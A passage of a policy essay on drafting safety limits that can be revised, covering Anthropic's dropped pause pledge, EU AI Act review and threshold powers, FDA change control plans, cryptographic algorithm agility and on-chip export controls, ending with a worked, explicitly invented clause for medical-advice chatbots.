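These problems seem to favour limits that people can adjust as they learn, and a rigid limit does give up option value, but it still applies when someone would make money by removing it. Before deployment, a company may not know which of its products a limit will stop, so it has little reason to object. Later, it may have a finished product, impatient customers and a competitor about to release something similar. It will then find reasons to doubt the limit, some of which may be valid.

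Suppose a company reaches its safety limit ten times. In eight cases the danger is real, and in two the limit is out of date and the product is safe. If nobody can waive the limit, the company suffers two needless delays, at a hypothetical cost of €50 million each. If managers can waive it, they release the two safe products, but under pressure they also release one of the eight dangerous ones. The rigid limit is better if that mistake costs more than the €100 million lost to delays. A few hours of lost service would probably cost less, so managers should have discretion over limits that prevent only that. A fatal accident or the release of dangerous model weights could easily cost more.

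The result depends on how often the limit is out of date and how badly pressure distorts the managers' judgement. Companies rarely publish evidence about either. A rigid limit also protects nobody if its value was wrong from the start, as the 56-bit key length in the DES encryption standard was.

In the older cases, loosening a limit was quicker than tightening one. Raising the speed limit in Regulation 157 took 27 months from the first proposal, whereas agencies could still use DES almost nine years after it was publicly broken. This is partly because a car approved for 60 km/h automatically satisfies a limit of 130, while a stricter rule means replacing or updating products already in use. The same difference will exist for almost any limit. Since tightening is slow even when the procedure is easy, procedural obstacles do the most good when they apply to loosening.

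### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a company's attempt to bind itself in this way. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause the training or deployment of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. As Semafor and Transformer reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

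Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that had stopped would no longer be able to do useful safety research on advanced models. It also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped when it wrote the first version. And a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, without outside help.

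The argument about competition has some force. If three companies are about to release equally dangerous models and one pauses, the public still faces the other two. A pause by one company would reduce the danger only if its model was more dangerous than the others, or if its example persuaded the other companies or a government to act. But all three companies can reason this way, and then none of them pauses. The pledge was also supposed to matter most when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. A promise that lapses when a competitor is close behind will rarely apply in an industry where the leading companies are usually close together.

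The point about testing is stronger. A pledge tied to dangerous capabilities addresses what people are worried about, but the company has to judge whether its own model has reached the specified level, and a lot of money depends on the answer. A compute threshold leaves much less room for that judgement, but it can miss the capabilities that matter, as GPT-5 and R1 show.

The pledge lasted 29 months. Anthropic wrote it, interpreted it and could replace it without anyone else's consent, so it is little evidence of how limits would fare if a company could not change them itself. A law that applied to every competitor would remove the worry about pausing alone, at least within one country. Legislators could still yield to pressure, as the EU's did when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in the same year. SB 53 is weaker than such a law. It requires large developers to publish a safety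 framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. California can penalise a company for breaking its published rules, but the company can loosen them first.

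## Writing safety limits so that they can be revised

Drafters have several ways to keep a safety limit correctable without making it easy to drop, and legislators have already used most of them for AI. When they fail, it is often because the text allows someone to do nothing.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review clause obliges someone to reconsider a rule by a certain date, but it doesn't change the rule. NBS kept its promise to review DES every five years and reaffirmed the 56-bit key three times.

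The EU's AI Act is reviewed more often, with *Article 112* requiring the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out in May and drew on meetings with member states about a year earlier. Most of the states present saw no need to change the list of bans, and many said the same about high-risk uses. They pointed out that enforcement had not begun, so they had almost no experience to judge by. One state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to create or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the danger and put the idea aside for further monitoring.

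Legislators have since made the timing worse by postponing the first high-risk duties to December 2027 while leaving the yearly reviews on their old schedule. The next one or two reviews will therefore have little more evidence to draw on. It would have been better to count the reviews from the day enforcement starts. The yearly reviews are also not required to cover the compute threshold. A wider evaluation of the Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that, but the Act requires the Commission to propose amendments only "where appropriate".

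An expiry clause is stronger because the rule ends unless someone renews it. This suits a provisional test method, which a committee might otherwise leave in place out of habit. But an expiry clause can be dangerous for a safety rule, which may lapse even when few people want it to end. The US programme that required about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorist attack lapsed in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate did not act in time.

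Drafters can avoid this by putting the expiry date on the permission instead of on the limit. If a company's approval to sell a product ends after five years and the regulator does nothing, the product comes off the market and the protection stays in place. However, a slow regulator can then keep a safe product from its users.

### A power to change the number

Legislators can also let a regulator change a numerical threshold without new legislation. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change.

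The procedure is fairly quick. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though changes already in force would stand.

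The Commission has had plenty of encouragement to use this power. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre coordinated a group of experts who wrote six reports on classifying general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. But the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act's published text still had the original number in September 2026.

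Legislators took just over eight months to postpone the high-risk duties through an ordinary law, from the Commission's proposal to the law's entry into force. The Commission was still considering whether to use its shortcut for changing the compute threshold when that law was finished, so procedure can't explain the delay. Part of the difficulty is that a higher threshold would miss more of the efficient models like DeepSeek's R1. But the Commission can also classify individual models as systemic risks under Article 51, whatever their training compute.

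California chose a weaker version. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that include the compute threshold, but only the legislature can change them. Under the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency could have revised the threshold by regulation. Keeping the decision with elected legislators is defensible because a new threshold can bring groups of companies under the law or release them from it, but it means the threshold will change only as fast as any other law.

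A regulator's power to amend a threshold would be more useful if certain findings triggered a review. For example, if an expert panel found that a model below the threshold matched the abilities of those above it, the law could require the regulator to publish a decision within six months. The regulator could still leave the threshold unchanged, but it would have to explain why.

### Dated and undated references

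Sometimes a limit changes because the rule refers to another document that is later revised. If a law requires products to meet "Standard X:2020", the reference is dated and only the 2020 edition counts. If the law refers to "Standard X" without a year, the latest edition applies, so the legal requirement changes whenever the committee revises the standard.

Dated references are predictable but go out of date. US federal agencies must use them when they make an outside standard part of a regulation. Since February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required medical device makers to follow the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, a quality management standard. If ISO publishes a better edition, the FDA must amend its regulation before the new text becomes binding.

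An undated reference avoids this delay by giving lawmakers' power to a committee they don't control. The committee may loosen the standard or add a requirement that makes sense for factories but not for hospitals. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, accepted the "latest version" of NIST's voluntary risk management framework as a basis for a company's defence. A later US government could therefore have changed what counted as careful conduct in Colorado by rewriting the framework.

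Whether a reference to a standard should be dated or undated depends on what it is for. A numerical limit needs a dated reference, because someone accountable should approve each change. A reference to a list of known security flaws is more useful undated, since last year's list will omit the newest ones. A drafter can combine the two by naming a dated edition and having its successor apply automatically after six months unless the regulator objects.

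### Changes approved in advance

AI products change too often for a regulator to assess every version from scratch. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without applying again.

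Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan might let the maker retrain the program on images from those scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a reserved set of test images. A plan like this can also get a safety fix to patients months earlier.

One weakness is that the maker can keep testing new versions until one passes. If each inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests 20 of them on independent sets of images, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Reusing the same images is also a problem, because engineers gradually fit the program to them. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the maker to report failures as well as successes.

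The AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a copy of the provision, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation, whereas an FDA plan can also cover updates that engineers make by hand.

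*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, uses a hypothetical hospital to show how an approved change can still cause problems. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses this estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards, with looser settings for low-risk patients. The first program's provider then recalibrates it, as its approved plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients.

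Some of those patients might now move from the high-risk group to the low-risk one. The ward program would then monitor them less closely, although nobody has tested it on a low-risk group that includes them. The hospital could become less safe even if each program met its own requirements. A plan for a program whose results other programs use should require the provider to warn the hospital before an update and allow time to test the programs together.

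CERRE also points out that providers choose how broadly to describe their system at the first assessment. A broad description can let them avoid later assessments, so regulators should ask for evidence on every change it would permit. This is harder for general-purpose systems because they usually have no first assessment to compare a change with.

### Algorithms that can be replaced

Engineers who design encryption protocols expect their algorithms to fail eventually. *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696; Housley, 2015) sets out the IETF's advice on preparing for this.

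A protocol should give each algorithm, or set of algorithms, an identifier. Two computers can then agree on one they both support, and engineers can add a new algorithm without redesigning the protocol. The list of algorithms that every product must support should be in a separate document, so that the IETF can update the list without revising the protocol's specification. The list can also give developers advance notice by marking a compulsory algorithm "MUST-" if the IETF expects to downgrade it, and a recommended one "SHOULD+" if it is likely to become compulsory.

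A safety standard could use this arrangement by putting its numerical limits in an annex with a faster revision procedure. A committee could then change a limit without reopening arguments about the rest of the text.

Adding a better algorithm is much easier than removing the old one. Administrators worry that some customers won't be able to connect, so they leave weak algorithms switched on. In 2015, two groups of researchers showed how dangerous this was. US export rules in the 1990s allowed only deliberately weak encryption in many products sold abroad, and servers supported it so that foreign users could connect. The government relaxed those rules around 2000, but many servers still accepted the weak encryption 15 years later.

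In an attack called FREAK, someone who could intercept a connection could use a flaw in several popular modern browsers to trick the browser and server into using the weak encryption, then break it. When researchers announced FREAK in March 2015, they reported that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates trusted by browsers had been vulnerable, including those of 9.6 per cent of the million most popular sites. Two months later, a second group described Logjam, a related attack that affected 8.4 per cent of the top million sites. People whose up-to-date software supported strong encryption were at risk because the servers also remained compatible with software that hardly anyone used.

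Housley recommends protecting the negotiation so that an attacker can't alter the list of algorithms unnoticed. Developers should also be able to measure how many users have moved to the new algorithm, because administrators are more willing to switch off the old one when they know whom this will affect. Administrators eventually have to refuse the old algorithm, either on a common date or on one that each organisation chooses. Browser makers helped by showing warnings when a site used outdated encryption, which gave customers a reason to complain.

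Revising any other limit also requires an end date for the old value. Without one, manufacturers may continue to sell products built to the old value after a committee publishes a stricter one.

### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

Because companies often have more to gain from loosening a limit than from tightening it, drafters can make a limit harder to loosen than to tighten. US law, for example, allows the Department of Energy to tighten an energy-efficiency standard for household appliances but not to weaken it.

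The AI Act makes a milder distinction between adding limits and removing them. To add a high-risk use, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of eight listed areas and is at least as risky as those already on the list. To remove one, as the European Commission report explains, it must show both that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection. The 2026 regulation applies a similar condition to AI in products already covered by other safety laws. The Commission can reduce duties for these only if the other law protects people at least as well and overall protection doesn't fall. Both conditions bind only the Commission, so Parliament and the Council did not have to meet either when they postponed the duties.

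An asymmetric rule makes sense when a limit that is too loose could cause irreversible harm, while one that is too strict mainly causes expense or delay. It works badly when a strict limit can also kill people, for example by keeping a useful medical device out of hospitals. It can also make limits steadily stricter for no good reason. If a regulator lowers a limit of 100 by a tenth every year for ten years and never raises it, the limit ends at about 35, even if half of the reductions were mistakes.

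To keep false alarms from becoming permanent, the law can let a regulator tighten a limit immediately but make the change expire after a year unless the regulator confirms it with evidence. Loosening a limit can require evidence first.

### When the limit is inside a chip

All these tools work only if someone can change the products as well as the text. That is difficult with chips because part of their behaviour is fixed at the factory. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia designed a version that exchanged data at 400. The government changed the rule a year later to cover that version, but it couldn't change the chips Nvidia had already delivered.

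Some policymakers want AI chips to enforce such rules after sale, starting with a check on their location. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A slower reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

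The parts of such a system differ greatly in how easily anyone can revise them:

| Part | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|
| Permitted countries and maximum reply time, stored on the server | Yes, at once |
| Chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it | Yes, if the owner installs an update signed with the right key |
| Record of the oldest firmware the chip will accept | Often only forwards, because the chip burns a tiny fuse that nobody can restore |
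| First code the chip runs, and the key it uses to check updates | Usually not |
| Circuits that set its maximum speed | No, though firmware may be able to impose a lower limit |

A mistake in the unchangeable parts can last as long as the hardware. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the code that runs first when an Nvidia chip used in the Nintendo Switch starts up. Nintendo could correct new consoles but not the roughly 15 million it had already sold. If a location check depended on code with a similar flaw, owners might be able to disable the check permanently. The best design would put as little as possible in the unchangeable parts and keep every number that might change on the server or in the firmware.

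The key for signing updates gives its holder great power over the chips, and at present the manufacturer normally holds it. A government with the key could respond faster to smuggling, but it could also disable foreign customers' chips in a trade dispute, and a thief who stole the key might be able to do the same. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches", partly for this reason. The security concern is real, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off.

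One solution is to divide control among five organisations in different countries and require several of them to approve an update. Suppose each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being hacked or coerced. If any two can approve an update, the chance that enough are compromised to approve an improper one is about 8 per cent. If four must agree, it falls to about 0.05 per cent. But if each organisation also has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency, there is about an 8 per cent chance that fewer than four can respond. A reasonable rule would require two approvals for a security fix that leaves the chip working and four for any update that could disable it.

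In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and House members introduced their own version soon afterwards. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export, and have officials study further security mechanisms. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. That December, Nvidia said it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. Voluntary software of this kind is easy to revise, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

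### A clause for an invented limit

Suppose a regulator wants to set a firm limit on harmful answers from AI chatbots that give advice about medicines. The clause needs a way to correct the limit, because a poorly chosen number would do more harm here than if it only triggered an investigation. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest using some numbers to trigger investigations instead of bans, such as a consistent 20 per cent gap in job-evaluation scores between protected groups. The figures in the chatbot example are invented.

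| Element | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Limit | A chatbot may give no more than 2 harmful answers per 1,000 questions. |
| Method | An accredited laboratory asks 10,000 unpublished questions from the 2027 edition of the test. An answer is harmful if two of three pharmacists judge that following it could cause serious injury. The chatbot passes with 12 or fewer. |
| Trigger for tightening | The regulator confirms a third hospital admission linked to such chatbots within 12 months. |
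| Trigger for loosening | Published evidence shows that a chatbot that failed the test does less harm than the sources people use instead. |
| Who decides | The medicines regulator, after publishing advice from experts with no financial interest. |
| Deadline | 60 days for tightening and 180 days for loosening. Parliament then has 90 days to block a looser limit. |
| If the regulator does not decide | After a tightening trigger, the limit falls to 1 per 1,000, with a pass mark of 4. Providers have 30 days to comply. The change expires after a year unless the regulator confirms it. After a loosening trigger, the limit stays the same, and the applicant can ask a court to order a decision. |

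The pass mark is 12 instead of 20 to allow for luck. A chatbot that gives exactly 2 harmful answers per 1,000 would average 20 in the test and have about a 4 per cent chance of scoring 12 or fewer. But a chatbot with a true rate of 1.5 per 1,000, which is within the limit, would fail almost three times in four. A longer test would make fewer such mistakes but cost more.

In the first scenario, the limit is too lax. People ask these chatbots a million questions a month, so if the chatbots just meet the limit, together they give 2,000 harmful answers a month. The regulator confirms the third hospital admission on 1 March but can't agree on a response, so the stricter limit applies from 30 April, and providers have to meet it by 30 May. If the regulator later confirms the change, chatbots give at most about 51,000 harmful answers over four years, 6,000 of them in the first three months. Without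 the change, the total could have reached 96,000 during a four-year wait for a revised standard.

The clause's weak point is its trigger. If doctors recognise only one in ten of the hospital admissions that chatbots cause, about 30 people will have been admitted before the regulator confirms the third case. The clause would work better if hospitals had to ask poisoned patients where they got their advice.

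In the second scenario, the limit is too strict. A new chatbot gives 3 harmful answers per 1,000 and fails the test, but a good study finds that people who use a search engine instead get harmful advice 6 times per 1,000. If they ask a million questions a month, the limit causes 3,000 extra harmful answers each month. The regulator takes its full 180 days and Parliament takes 90, so the limit rises to 4 after nine months and 27,000 extra harmful answers.

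The slow procedure for loosening the limit is therefore hard to justify here. The provider runs the chatbot on its own servers, so the regulator could restore the old limit within days if the study proved wrong. A better clause would let the chatbot operate under a temporary permit after 30 days, with close monitoring and an automatic end date. If the provider wanted to publish the chatbot's weights, the full nine months would be reasonable, because nobody could recall them afterwards.
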